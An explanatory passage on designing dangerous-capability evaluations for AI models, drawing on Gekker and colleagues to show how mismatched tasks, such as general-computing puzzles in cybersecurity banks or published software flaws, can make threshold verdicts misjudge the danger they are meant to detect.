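A verdict can be correct about a set of tasks and still be wrong about the danger the threshold is meant to detect. Gekker and colleagues recommend starting with the decision to be made and the ways someone could cause harm, then working out which capabilities would make a critical difference, and only then choosing tasks and a threshold.

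Evaluators who reuse existing tasks can easily skip these steps. Several groups have tested models on challenges from CSAW, a cybersecurity competition for people. According to Gekker and colleagues, some of these challenges test general computer science rather than security, such as finding a path through a maze. Suppose a third of the items in a bank are like this, and a model gets 90% of them right but only 35% of the security items. Its overall success rate is 53%, and the rule of eight gives the verdict "exceeds" 74% of the time. On the security items alone, the model would get that verdict less than 1% of the time.

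The tasks can also miss part of the danger. If a test of whether a model can find new software flaws uses published ones, the model may remember them or look them up. Its score then shows that it can exploit known flaws rather than find new ones. Similarly, a model can answer multiple-choice questions about a hazardous procedure by eliminating wrong options, without being able to carry out the procedure.

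The remedy is for experts to review each task against the harm it represents, and to do so again as circumstances change. In Gekker and colleagues' example of self-spreading code, the threshold depends on whether standard security products would detect the code. A verdict based on this year's products may no longer hold once power stations and other critical systems use different ones.
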